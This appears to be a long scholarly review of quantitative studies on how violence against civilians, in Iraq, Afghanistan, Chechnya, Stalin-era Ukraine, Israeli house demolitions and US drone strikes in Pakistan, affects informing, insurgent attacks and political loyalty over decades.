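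Suicide bombings fit less well with the explanation that civilians inform on insurgents. Condra and Shapiro class them among the attacks that informers can do least to stop, so a surge of tips should have left their number unchanged or even increased it. Instead, they became less common after insurgents killed civilians. That looks more like restraint, with insurgents cutting back on a tactic that kills many bystanders after it has caused an outcry. Condra and Shapiro reject restraint as the general explanation because mortar fire, the least precise kind of attack, did not decline at the same time.

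They also considered whether the soldiers' habits could explain the whole pattern. Units that patrol in armoured vehicles, or that rarely talk to residents, might both kill more civilians and suffer more attacks. If so, the Coalition should have killed more civilians per attack in dense cities, where heavy weapons do the most accidental harm, and fewer where units started many small aid projects. Neither was true, though the number of aid projects is only a rough measure of how much soldiers talked to residents.

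Killings by unknown people, which mostly left bodies by the roadside and no claim of responsibility, were also followed by fewer attacks on troops. The drop per death was almost as large as after insurgent killings. Condra and Shapiro mention two possible explanations. Residents may have guessed who was responsible and informed on them, or the killers may have been insurgents who had less time to attack soldiers that week.

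Direct evidence came later, when the military declassified records of tips to its hotlines in Iraq. Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, found that tips fell after Coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. The earlier study had to assume this response. Shaver and Shapiro did not test whether more tips led to more arrests or fewer attacks.

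### The same question in Afghanistan

Many officials believed that civilian deaths were losing them the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in 2009, called the issue "literally how we lose the war". ISAF was fighting the Taliban, an Islamist movement that had been out of power since 2001.

An early study seemed to support McChrystal's view for Afghanistan and contradict the Iraqi results. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) matched districts with similar past trends in violence. They estimated that a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians led to six more violent incidents in an average-sized Afghan district over the next six weeks. The reaction did not spread to other provinces, and they found none in Iraq.

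In 2012, two researchers from the 2010 study reported an effect in Iraq. The two studies examined somewhat different questions, which may partly explain why their findings differ. The 2010 study tested for a slow build-up, or "revenge effect," while the 2012 study measured week-to-week changes, which faded within about a month.

Condra and Shapiro suggest that the wars also differed. Insurgents who have plenty of fighters but fear informers benefit at once from a killing that silences a few neighbours. Insurgents who are short of fighters benefit mainly from the recruits a killing brings in, who take weeks or months to appear. They think Iraq was the first kind of war and Afghanistan, which was more rural, was closer to the second. The second kind also looks more like Chechnya, where fighters explained attacks as revenge for relatives who had died many months before.

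### Asking about the Taliban without asking

Hirose, Imai and Lyall found in *Can Civilian Attitudes Predict Insurgent Violence?* that Afghan villages friendlier to international forces in early 2011 had more insurgent attacks over the rest of that year's fighting season. Insurgents seem to have targeted their opponents' supporters, so a rise in attacks does not always mean that a village has moved towards the insurgents.

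For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Lyall, Blair and Imai did not ask villagers directly whether they supported the Taliban, because people in a war zone hide their opinions. Their interviewers visited 204 villages in five provinces where most people are Pashtuns, the ethnic group from which the Taliban drew most of its members, and asked about reforms such as changes to the prison system. They told some people, chosen at random, that ISAF backed the reform, told others that the Taliban did, and did not tell the rest who backed it.

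Suppose that villagers who hear no endorsement rate the prison reform 3.5 out of 5 on average, and those who hear that ISAF backs it rate it 3.1 (these figures are invented). The reform is the same in both versions, so the difference of 0.4 reflects what people think of ISAF. No respondent has said anything about ISAF, and nobody could infer a person's opinion of it from a single answer sheet. The method is less precise as a result, because it reveals attitudes only by comparing groups and needs many respondents to detect small differences.

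Lyall and colleagues found that people who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but people who reported harm by the Taliban did not support ISAF more. They attribute this difference to a bias in favour of one's own group. People tend to excuse harm by their own side as an accident or a necessity, and to treat harm by outsiders as proof of what outsiders are like. An American officer who apologised and paid compensation would still face this bias, which would benefit a Taliban commander.

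A 2010 Pentagon report attributed 80 percent of civilian casualties to insurgents but said Afghans held foreign forces accountable for all of them. Some villagers may have reasoned that the Taliban would not have planted bombs on their road if foreign troops had not patrolled it.

The main weakness of the evidence is that harm did not fall on villagers at random. A family whose sons were close to the Taliban might have been more likely to come under ISAF fire, and might have preferred the Taliban all along. People's loyalties may also affect whom they remember as having hurt them, especially when both sides were shooting. The experiment randomised the endorsement, not the harm, so it measures attitudes well but does not show for certain how people came to hold them.

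### Afghan airstrikes and Chechen shells

Lyall also studied insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, and found the reverse of his result for Chechnya. His working paper *Bombing to Lose?* uses US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 air operations between 2006 and 2011, including airstrikes and "shows of force", in which aircraft fly low to frighten people without firing. He matched places that aircraft had struck with similar places that they had not, as he had done with Chechen villages. Insurgent attacks rose after airstrikes, compared with the matched places, and stayed higher for at least 90 days. In Chechnya, shelling had cut attacks by about a quarter over a period of the same length.

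Lyall found that civilian casualties explained little of the rise in insurgent attacks after airstrikes, which suggests that anger over civilian deaths was not the main cause. He thinks the insurgents were protecting their reputation. An airstrike shows villagers that the insurgents can be hit, so they attack to show that they are still there and willing to fight. On this account the villagers matter as an audience, and an airstrike that kills no civilians would provoke much the same response.

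That seems to conflict with the 2010 study by Condra and colleagues, who found that civilian casualties raised violence in Afghanistan. They counted casualties from all kinds of ISAF operations, not only air attacks, which may explain the difference. Civilian casualties may also be partly a sign that ISAF had just used a lot of force in a place, in which case some of what they call revenge would be insurgents responding to the force itself.

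The reputation argument might also explain the difference from Chechnya. An insurgent group can answer a strike only if it still has enough men and weapons. The Taliban had a refuge across the border in Pakistan and a steady supply of recruits. The Chechen insurgency was small and shrinking, and Lyall thought local fighters there depended heavily on their own villages. Random shelling is also not a challenge to any particular group, so local fighters do not lose standing with their neighbours when a drunk gunner's shell lands in a field.

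The results may also differ because the Chechen shells fell more or less by chance, while aircraft in Afghanistan usually went where somebody had seen insurgents or where troops were already under fire. As in the first Vietnam study, matching cannot control for what a commander knew when he called for the aircraft, so the bombing may look more counterproductive than it was.

### Tips after insurgent attacks

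The survey experiment suggests that the Taliban could harm civilians without driving them to the other side. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) shows that doing so still hurt the Taliban. The study uses declassified records of 97,006 tips that Afghans gave to ISAF or Afghan forces through hotlines, chance conversations with soldiers and regular informants. An average district, with about 63,700 people, produced one tip every two weeks.

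They measured how many tips a district gave in the week after an insurgent attack that killed or wounded civilians. They compared each district with itself at other times, accounted for countrywide events that week, and adjusted for the number of shootings, mortar or rocket attacks and bombs in each of the four previous weeks. They argue that the remaining variation in civilian casualties depends mostly on who happened to be nearby, as in Iraq.

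A rise of one standard deviation in such incidents, about one extra incident every three weeks in an average district, was followed by 12 percent more tips the next week. This is a small effect, 0.03 standard deviations. The estimates imply one extra tip for every five or six incidents and, since incidents were rare, that they prompted only about 2 percent of all the tips soldiers received. The paper's introduction calls the increase in tips fourfold, which does not follow from these estimates.

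Tips rose after roadside bombs hurt civilians but did not clearly change after mortar and rocket attacks. Residents generally know who plants roadside bombs, whereas a rocket may come from several kilometres away and either side could have fired it. If people were reacting only to danger, the type of weapon should have mattered less. This is some of the best evidence from either war that civilians respond to who is to blame, not only to the harm.

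Soldiers also found and cleared more roadside bombs and hidden weapons after weeks with more tips about bombs. After weeks with more tips of any kind, they captured more insurgents and raided more safe houses. Wright and colleagues describe the gain as about one extra bomb cleared for every 12 bomb tips, but their published coefficient implies about one for every 24. By the same arithmetic, it took nearly 80 tips to produce one extra captured insurgent the following week. These estimates count only what happened soon afterwards, so they would miss a tip that led to an arrest two months later.

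A growing Taliban presence could have caused more accidents and also given people more to report. Wright and colleagues tested for this by comparing weeks only within the same district and year. The estimates kept the same direction and changed little in size, though some became less precise. The records include only casualties that government forces saw or were present for, so the study missed some incidents, and the true effect is probably larger than estimated.

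Shaver and Shapiro showed that tips in Iraq fell after coalition forces killed civilians, but there is no such test for ISAF or Afghan soldiers in Afghanistan. In about 2007, ISAF began recording the civilians its own side harmed. Despite years of requests, Wright and colleagues could not get detailed figures released. The public versions cover only some years and give monthly totals for whole regions.

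The gap could also distort their result on insurgent violence. If government forces tended to harm fewer civilians in weeks when insurgents harmed more, some of the extra tips might have been a response to the soldiers' restraint. To check, Wright and colleagues used a survey of 86,524 Afghans in 2013 and 2014. About 45 percent said they were "very likely" to report a roadside bomb. People who thought the government side took too little care to avoid hurting civilians were about 9 percentage points less likely to say so, and people who thought this of the insurgents were about 11 points more likely. Leaving either opinion out of the calculation hardly changed the estimate for the other.

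In this survey, civilians appear to react almost equally to harm by either side, unlike in the survey experiment of Lyall and colleagues. But this survey used direct questions, and a man who already hated the Taliban would probably both call it careless and promise to report its bombs. The surveys also measure different things. Someone may report a bomb on the road to his children's school and still dislike the foreigners who come to remove it. Informing is a form of collaboration that does not require loyalty, so Taliban killings of civilians could lead more people to inform without increasing support for ISAF.

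The Taliban leadership seems to have believed that killing civilians would lose it support. In its 2009 rulebook, it told fighters to take "the utmost steps" to avoid civilian deaths in suicide attacks. Its spokesmen also worked to shift the blame for civilian deaths onto the foreigners, which is an easier way to keep that support.

None of this decided the war, which the Taliban won in 2021. Wright and colleagues cite an intelligence analyst who said of one American campaign against insurgent leaders that the insurgents replaced every leader within two or three weeks. Better information helps soldiers find more insurgents and bombs, but it does little against an organisation that can replace them.

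### Paying for the damage

If civilians act on blame, the side that harmed them may be able to reduce the backlash afterwards. Lyall (2019), in *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars*, studied an American-funded programme that helped Afghan families harmed by the fighting. He compared insurgent attacks in places where the aid arrived with those in comparable places where it did not. Attacks on international forces were 23 percent lower where it arrived, but attacks on Afghan government forces did not change.

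If the aid had made villagers more willing to inform on insurgents in general, it should also have helped Afghan soldiers and police, who were fighting the same insurgents in the same places. Instead, it seems to have reduced hostility towards the foreigners in particular, as expected if villagers judged each force by its own actions. Insurgents who wanted the aid to continue might also have spared the foreigners who were paying for it, which would produce the same pattern without any change in how the families felt.

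Lyall and colleagues had found that Pashtun villagers held harm against ISAF more readily than against the Taliban. The fall of nearly a quarter in attacks also suggests that ISAF could reduce at least some of this resentment. But fewer attacks on foreign troops did not help the Afghan government, which still had to govern the same villagers after those troops left.

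## Ukraine under Stalin: obedience while the threat lasted

The studies of Vietnam, Chechnya, Iraq and Afghanistan follow civilians for a few years at most, usually while the perpetrator was still present. They can show that people stopped resisting, but not whether those people would start again once nobody could punish them. Souleimanov expects that many Chechens would. Researchers can study this question in Ukraine, where Soviet policies starved more than three million people between 1932 and 1934. Over the next eighty years, Moscow lost and regained the power to punish the survivors and their descendants.

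### How a bad harvest became a punishment

When too few peasants joined collective farms voluntarily, the Soviet government forced them to join and demanded a fixed quota of grain from each farm. Bad weather, pests and mismanagement cut the harvest by 30 to 35 percent between 1930 and 1932, and many farms could not meet their quotas. Ukrainian party leaders refused to accept "objective causes like rain" as an excuse and treated the shortfall as sabotage.

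Agents went from house to house taking food, livestock and seed. Villages that missed their targets got higher quotas for the next harvest, and officials barred them from buying food or borrowing. The state banned household gardens and fishing, and its new internal passports kept hungry villagers from looking for food elsewhere. About a tenth of Ukraine's population died.

Historians disagree about whether Stalin meant to kill Ukrainians or caused the famine through his economic policy and then made it worse. According to *Stalin's Famine*, a post on the academic blog Broadstreet, Ukraine had 20 percent of the Soviet population and at least 40 percent of the famine deaths. Either way, the punishment was indiscriminate, because officials picked out villages that had missed their quotas and starved everyone in them.

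### Using the weather to isolate the famine's effect

Officials may have repressed some districts more harshly because those districts were already hostile to Moscow. To separate the effect of repression from that earlier hostility, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, use weather as an instrument, as Dell and Querubin used the rounding of hamlet scores.

Rozenas and Zhukov compared 386 districts, using 1933 borders, and took each district's death toll from estimates based on Soviet census figures. Another researcher's count from death registers gives a quite different national total, but the two sets of figures are almost perfectly correlated across districts (0.98). For each month of 1931 and 1932, Rozenas and Zhukov measured how far each district's rainfall and temperature departed from its late-1920s norm. They combined these departures into the index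 that best predicted famine deaths. Districts with worse weather lost more people.

To test whether the weather had affected later politics other than through the famine, Rozenas and Zhukov looked at western Ukraine, which had a similar climate but belonged to other countries until 1939 and escaped the famine. There, bad weather in those two years did not predict later politics the way it did in Soviet Ukraine.

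Bad weather contributed to the famine deaths, but in a 2017 survey, people living where the weather had been worst were more likely to call the famine a deliberate attempt to destroy Ukrainians and less likely to attribute it to crop failure. Officials had punished those places most visibly because their grain fell short.

### Eight decades of political behaviour

Rozenas and Zhukov tracked five kinds of behaviour. The earliest is support for the Red partisans, pro-Soviet guerrillas who fought behind German lines. Few partisan camps in a district suggest that residents gave them little help. The second is voting against the only candidate on postwar Soviet ballots, which was risky because officials rarely enforced secrecy. The other three are anti-Soviet protests, votes against pro-Russian parties in independent Ukraine, and protests while the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych was in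 office.

The table shows how much doubling the famine death rate changed each outcome, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more opposition to Moscow. The 95 percent confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Behaviour | Could Moscow punish it? | Effect, using the weather | Effect, simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little support for Red partisans, 1941–1944 | Mostly not | +0.77 (0.59 to 0.95) | +0.35 |
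| Votes against the Soviet candidate, 1946–1958 | Yes | −0.45 (−0.72 to −0.18) | −0.44 |
| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–1991 | Inconsistently | +0.45 (0.16 to 0.74) | +0.07 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties, 2002–2014 | No | +0.36 (0.24 to 0.48) | +0.19 |
| Protests under Yanukovych, 2009–2013 | No | +0.50 (0.17 to 0.83) | +0.05 |

A change of 0.45 standard deviations would move a median district to about a third of the way from one end of the ranking. Harder-hit districts thus opposed Moscow more than others did in every period except the one when it could reliably punish them. Their obedience from 1946 to 1958, which Rozenas and Zhukov call behavioural loyalty, was compliance, like the votes farmers in Hiep Hoa cast the morning after a communist rally.

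The yearly figures show the change over the course of the war. In 1941, districts that had starved gave the partisans the least help. One woman remembered being happy to see the Germans, who "were going to save us from the Communists". The gap narrowed as the Red Army won at Stalingrad and Kursk in 1943, and by 1944 the same districts helped the partisans more than others did. The 1944 figure is the least reliable, because the Red Army had by then retaken much of the country and the partisans had less need for camps.

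Something similar happened in the last years of the Soviet Union. The famine's effect on protests peaked in the winter of 1989–1990, after the share of Soviet protests that ended in arrests had fallen from 14 percent in August to 2 percent in January. It weakened late in 1990, when arrests rose again, and recovered after the army withdrew from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, early in 1991.

A study of only the 1946 to 1958 elections would have found that starving a district made it loyal, while a study of only 1989 would have found that it made the district rebellious. Lyall's 90-day window in Chechnya has the same limitation on a much smaller scale. Stalin's government is as likely as any to have passed the threshold at which Zhukov, in his later work, expects resistance to collapse. Resistance did collapse in these districts, but only for as long as Moscow could credibly threaten more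 violence. That lasted four decades, which may have been enough for a ruler who wanted only compliance.

### Other ways to explain the reversals

The people who starved probably differed from those who survived, but this does not explain the reversals. If the most stubborn opponents of the collective farms died first, the survivors would have been an obedient group even if the famine had changed nobody's mind. But then they should also have been obedient in 1941, when they gave the partisans little help. Newcomers do not explain the reversals either. Most of the settlers the government sent to replace the dead soon left, and the famine had no measurable effect on the ethnic make-up of districts in 1939.

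Survivors may instead have learned to obey whoever was in charge. The Germans also seized grain, and threatened peasants with renewed famine if they helped the partisans, so frightened people would have avoided the partisans until the Soviets were about to return. Fear could then explain everything up to 1958, but not the protests of 1987 to 1991, since frightened people should have stayed at home. The case for hidden opposition therefore depends a good deal on those protests, but the protest estimates are less secure than the others. The simple comparison finds almost no effect on protest, so the result comes entirely from the weather method, and Rozenas and Zhukov acknowledge that the weather may have influenced protest in some other way. The votes after 2002 are better evidence, because both methods find a clear effect.

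The timing of the famine's effect on voting suggests that later political discussion did not create the anti-Russian vote. Ukrainian politicians and journalists talked about the famine most around 2006 and 2007 and again after the protests that began in 2013, but its effect was largest between 2002 and 2004 and smallest in the two elections of 2014. Rozenas and Zhukov also looked for signs that Soviet propagandists had worked harder in the starved districts after the war, such as more statues of Lenin or better-known candidates, and found none.

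Evidence from the Red Army fits Rozenas and Zhukov's theory less well. They examined the records of 1,048,986 soldiers born in Soviet Ukraine to see whether German propaganda explained the disloyalty of the early war years. Men from starved districts deserted, defected or were captured more often, and were killed or wounded less often, though neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level. Propaganda is an unlikely cause, since these men had not lived under the Germans. But the army could shoot deserters, so the theory predicts that they would have obeyed. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2023), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, used more than 100 million personnel records and found results that match the theory. Soldiers from places with more repression before the war were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer medals for personal bravery,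 so they seem to have done what the army demanded and little more.

### Fear in eastern Ukraine after 2014

Rozenas and Zhukov used the 2017 survey to compare places instead of periods. Interviewers questioned 1,246 people in towns in three eastern provinces that the Ukrainian government held at the time. Russian-backed separatists had occupied half of these towns for up to 90 days in or after 2014.

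Rozenas and Zhukov scored each person's opposition to the pro-Russian forces on a five-point scale. In towns the separatists had never held, people who had lost relatives in the famine scored 0.38 points higher than others. In towns the separatists had held for 90 days, the difference was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The descendants of victims may have kept quiet there because they thought the separatists could come back. The most hostile families may also have moved away, which would produce the same pattern without anybody hiding an opinion.

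### Deportation from western Ukraine

After 1944 Moscow fought nationalist insurgents in the western lands it had annexed from Poland and its neighbours. The secret police often could not tell who was helping the insurgents. The police deported the families of suspects, and of men whose absence nobody could explain, to Siberia and the Far East. Sometimes they took a whole village, or replaced a family they could not find with another one. By conservative estimates this war killed 127,454 people, and the authorities deported another 266,206.

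Soviet deportations worked by the measure Lyall used in Chechnya, the change in insurgent attacks. Attacks in an average district fell by 39 percent immediately after deportations, compared with a rise of 7 percent after ordinary operations. *The Political Legacy of Violence* (Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov 2017) examines how people in the same districts voted sixty years later.

The police deported the most people from nationalist strongholds, so the study uses distance from the railway as an instrument for deportations. The police deported about 102 more people from districts within two miles of a line than from districts further away, and Austria-Hungary, imperial Russia and Poland had built the network before the conflict. In the 2012 parliamentary election, an increase of one standard deviation in deportations (289 people) lowered the pro-Russian parties' margin by 0.34 standard deviations,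 or about six points. In the 2014 parliamentary election the effect was under one point, partly because these parties had only about 3 percent of the vote left to lose in the west. The presidential elections of 2004 and 2014 showed no clear effect.

Railways predicted deportations only weakly, and in six of the seven elections the link falls short of a common rule of thumb for a reliable instrument. A second comparison supports the result. Local police and party chiefs decided how many people to deport, and some were far more zealous than others. They deported 810 people in Horodok district and 116 in neighbouring Yavoriv. Rozenas and colleagues compared polling stations within ten kilometres of the borders between such districts. The Soviets had drawn these borders only a few years before the deportations. For each standard deviation of extra deportations, the pro-Russian margin was 0.17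 to 0.19 standard deviations lower. Zealous chiefs may also have seized more property or arrested more people, so deportation may not be the only cause. A plain comparison, without either method, gives an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations.

The paper also has tentative evidence on selective violence. Where Red partisans had been strong during the war, the secret police inherited informers and could target people more accurately, and people there vote slightly more for pro-Russian parties today. But these districts probably suffered less violence overall. In one province, the authorities carried out 40 percent fewer operations in the former partisan districts than elsewhere. The smaller amount of violence, rather than its accuracy, could therefore explain the difference in votes.

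### What passes from grandparents to grandchildren

Few of the people who voted in 2012 could have remembered the deportations, so somebody must have passed the hostility on. Lupu and Peisakhin (*The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, 2017) studied how this happens among the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority whom the Soviet government deported to Central Asia in May 1944. Between 20 and 46 percent of the deportees died on the way or in the first year of exile, mostly from illness and hunger. The Tatars began to return to Crimea in 1989.

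In late 2014 interviewers spoke to 300 survivors from 300 families, along with 600 of their children and 1,004 of their grandchildren. The government had deported every family, not just the more rebellious ones. Lupu and Peisakhin measured the effect of violence by comparing families that had lost more relatives with families that had lost fewer.

The more deaths there were in the survivors' generation, the more strongly the grandchildren identified as Crimean Tatars and as victims, and the more likely they were to see Russia as a threat. They were also more likely to have voted in the 2014 referendum on joining Russia, and to have voted against joining. Lupu and Peisakhin conclude that families pass down an identity and a sense of danger, partly by talking about what happened, and that these shape how the grandchildren respond to political events.

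Families who talk about the deportation more often may also remember more of their dead, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Families in which everyone died left no grandchildren to interview. In Rozenas and Zhukov's survey, people from districts with many famine deaths held more anti-Russian views whether or not they had lost anyone themselves, which suggests that neighbours and friends pass on such views as well as relatives.

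The Crimean result is hard to reconcile with the idea that opposition appears only once the threat has gone. Russian troops had taken Crimea before the referendum, and Russia governed it at the time of the interviews, yet the grandchildren of the worst-hit families said they had voted against Moscow. They may have trusted the secrecy of the ballot, or not yet known how harshly the new authorities would treat opponents.

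Inherited hostility also does not always lead people to vote. Zhukov and Talibova (2018), in *Stalin's Terror and the Long-Term Political Effects of Mass Repression*, found lower turnout in communities that suffered more repression under Stalin, both in Russia between 2003 and 2012 and in Ukraine between 2004 and 2014. Staying away from the polls is neither resistance nor a show of loyalty.

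## House demolitions and drone strikes: punishment aimed at individuals

The evidence from western Ukraine could not separate the effect of accurate violence from the effect of using less violence. Israel's campaign against the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, comes closer to isolating accuracy, because the army demolished some houses because of something a resident had done and others because of their location. The American drone campaign in Pakistan offers different evidence, since the United States had no troops there and tried to find and kill particular militants from the air.

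### Two reasons to demolish a house

Suicide bombers die in their attacks, so the Israeli army threatened to punish their families instead. In a punitive demolition, soldiers destroyed or sealed the home of someone who had carried out an attack or whom the army suspected of planning or aiding one. British officials in Palestine wrote this penalty into law in 1945, and the Israeli army began using it in 1967. The army stopped in 1998 and resumed in October 2001, when it demolished the house of Sa'id al-Hutri, who had killed 21 Israelis in Tel Aviv.

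The army carried out precautionary demolitions to deny cover to snipers and smugglers. It cleared houses near the Egyptian border, Israeli settlements or army posts, or along roads that settlers used, without claiming that the residents had done anything wrong.

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared the effects of punitive and precautionary house demolitions. They obtained the date and place of each demolition from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation. The data covered 628 punitive demolitions between 2001 and 2005, in which 4,073 people lost their homes, and 1,172 precautionary demolitions in 2004 and 2005, which displaced 10,778. They used Israeli security records to find the home towns of 150 Palestinian suicide attackers.

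They note that little earlier evidence compared selective and indiscriminate measures when a government used both at once. In this uprising, one army demolished houses in a single population, and for two years it did so both selectively and indiscriminately.

### The effects on suicide attacks

For each of 16 Palestinian districts, Benmelech and colleagues counted how many suicide attackers came from the district each month and how many houses the army had demolished there the month before. The army demolished more houses where more attackers lived, so the higher number of attackers from districts with more punitive demolitions does not prove that demolitions backfire, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The researchers therefore compared each district with itself at other times and adjusted for how violent each year was overall.

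The table converts their estimates into the change in the number of suicide attackers from a district in the following month. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the army did in the district | Change in attackers the next month | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One punitive demolition | −5.9% | −9.2 to −2.5 |
| One precautionary demolition, leaving out Rafah | +5.2% | +1.2 to +9.4 |
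| One precautionary demolition, all districts | +1.8% | −0.7 to +4.4 |
| One extra day of curfew | +6.4% | +1.4 to +11.6 |
| One intended victim killed in a targeted killing | +14% | −20 to +63 |

In Benmelech and colleagues' estimates, each punitive demolition reduces suicide attacks by about as much as each precautionary demolition increases them. They report a fall of 11.7 percent after punitive demolitions and a rise of 48.7 percent after precautionary ones, but these figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, which is two houses for punitive demolitions and eight for precautionary ones.

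The evidence on precautionary demolitions is much weaker. It covers only 2004 and 2005, when 28 of the 150 attackers struck. More than half of the demolitions took place in Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border, and when the researchers include Rafah, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. They have some reason to call Rafah an outlier. Their model compounds the effect of each house, so at 5 percent a house, a month with 100 demolitions would have to produce more than 100 times the usual number of attackers, which is implausible. But if clearing houses provokes people, a backlash should be easiest to see in the place that lost the most houses. The estimate is also not statistically significant when the researchers use towns and villages instead of districts.

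A curfew confines everyone in a town. As with precautionary demolitions, more attackers came from a district after the army had imposed one.

Targeted killings fit the theory less well. The army chose its targets by name, yet the killings had no clear effect on suicide attacks. The operations also killed about three bystanders for every five intended targets, so survivors may not have seen the violence as selective. Benmelech and colleagues add that Palestinian groups made a point of retaliating quickly, and that the army used targeted killings mostly in violent periods when it had little territorial control.

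### Deterrence or arrests

The effect of punitive demolitions faded after about a month, and demolitions elsewhere in the region made no clear difference to a district. It is odd that the effect was so local if people were weighing the consequences, since the army applied the policy everywhere and a demolition in Jenin should have warned people in Hebron too. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers were short-sighted, or that the daily sight of a ruined house humiliated people into inaction.

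Arrests would explain the pattern more simply. Soldiers demolishing a suspect's home had to know who the suspect was, enter the town and surround the house, and they could detain other members of the group on the same visit. In 103 of the 114 cases with available information, the attacker came from the same district as the local commander who had sent him or her. Arresting such a group would reduce attacks from that district until its leaders formed a new group. Benmelech and colleagues had no figures on arrests by district, though they note that other researchers had linked arrests to fewer suicide attacks.

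They tried to rule out such explanations by leaving out the 20 cases in which the army had demolished a house soon after an attack, when it was most likely to be doing other things in the town. The estimates hardly changed. They also argue that the timing of the remaining demolitions was somewhat random, because it depended on how long the army took to identify a suspect and get the Supreme Court's approval. But many of the remaining houses belonged to people whom the army suspected or had already detained, so this check does not rule out arrests as an explanation. Adjusting for the year also does not account for sharp swings within a year, and 2002 was both the most violent year and the one with the most punitive demolitions.

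The effect is small. One version of the analysis, which measures the effect in attackers instead of percentages, implies about one fewer attacker the next month for every 170 houses demolished. On average, about 1,100 people lived in 170 such houses, and a suicide attack killed three or four. Over the whole uprising, the estimate implies about four fewer attackers, compared with the 150 who did attack. The true effect could be larger, because the threat of demolition might also deter people in months when the army demolishes nothing, which the method cannot detect. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that when terror campaigns begin and end depends more on politics than on military measures.

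### Punishing a family

Punitive demolition is selective only in that a potential attacker knows the family home will be spared if he or she does nothing, an assurance that shelling does not give. But the people who lose the house are relatives, and human rights organisations have told the Israeli Supreme Court that the policy is a war crime because it punishes people for what others did. The court has repeatedly declined to interfere. The Chechen militia that threatened insurgents' families also used harm to relatives as a deterrent, but it killed people rather than destroying property.

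The threat of demolition can also lead people to inform on their relatives. Israeli officials cite families who contacted the army to stop a planned attack and save their homes. An army committee under General Udi Shani still opposed demolitions. Shani told The New Republic that most of the professionals involved had wanted to continue because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. He said the committee's reasons included moral concerns and public relations.

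When families report planned attacks, they are collaborating under threat, but nobody has counted these reports. Benmelech and colleagues measured only suicide attacks, which caused over 60 percent of Israeli deaths from terrorism in these years. They had no information on where other attackers came from, and they acknowledge that demolitions might have increased other kinds of attacks. A month is also too short to detect the slow revenge that Souleimanov and Siroky found in Chechnya, or the hostility that lasted for generations in Ukrainian families.

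### Strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas

Israel could be selective because its soldiers could enter Palestinian towns. American soldiers could not operate openly in Pakistan's tribal areas, a mountainous region of about three million people on the Afghan border where the Pakistani state had little presence. Al-Qaida's leaders fled there after the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, and the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, an ally of the Afghan Taliban, also had bases there. In 2004 the United States began attacking militants in the region with drones, remotely piloted aircraft that can watch a place for a long time before firing. The strikes peaked in 2010 at about 120.

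Under Kalyvas's theory, an outside power with no territorial control should lack the information to target selectively. Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, argue that drones change this because they can gather information and kill without anyone on the ground. They compared weekly attacks on civilians and other non-combatants across the region's seven districts, called agencies, from January 2007 to September 2011, adjusting for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected the whole region in a given week.

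An agency had 0.88 militant attacks in an average week and 0.68 in a week with a drone strike, a drop of almost a quarter. The number of people killed or wounded fell from 2.77 to 1.73, though Johnston and Sarbahi warn that this drop probably overstates what drones could achieve. Attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often accused of working with the enemy, also fell slightly, but the data included only about 20 of them. Attacks fell further in weeks when a strike killed a militant leader. The researchers found no sign that militants had moved their attacks to places within 150 kilometres.

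They treat the exact week of a strike as close to random because clouds could hide a target, drones were scarce and not all carried weapons, and some strikes had to wait for officials' approval. But they found no firm effect beyond the week of the strike, and that week includes days before the strike, when it could not have prevented anything. A quiet Monday before a Friday strike, for example, is counted as evidence that the strike worked. Militants who are reorganising may also be easier to spot and less likely to attack, which would make drone strikes look effective even if they had no effect.

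### The fear of being found

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the US drone campaign in Pakistan as a whole instead of single strikes, using details of how the two countries had cooperated. In the year before the campaign, the area it would cover had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. During the campaign there were 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month.

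The strikes did too little damage to account for the whole drop. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to militants moving and communicating less to avoid being targeted, and trusting one another less. Johnston and Sarbahi quote letters, captured by American forces in 2011, that fit this explanation. In them, Osama bin Laden advised followers to stay in their safe houses on clear days and suggested moving to the Afghan province of Kunar, whose mountains and trees would hide them from aircraft.

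Surveillance can suppress attacks without changing any civilian's mind. Indiscriminate shelling also makes insurgents afraid to move, but it frightens everyone else as much. The comparison with the year before is weaker evidence than a comparison between places, because other changes in the area at the time could have contributed. Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, credits the results to drones combined with local partners and swift action, so drones alone might have achieved less.

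### Studies that found more attacks

Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, reached the opposite conclusion about terrorism in Pakistan as a whole. They studied 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 and used wind as an instrument, much as Rozenas and Zhukov used bad weather in Ukraine. Drones fly less well in strong gusts, so fewer strikes took place on windy days, and the wind should not otherwise affect terrorism. In a simple comparison, strikes appeared to make no difference. Using the wind method, they found that a strike led to more than four extra attacks a day over the following week, and they attribute 16 percent of all attacks and 2,964 deaths to the campaign.

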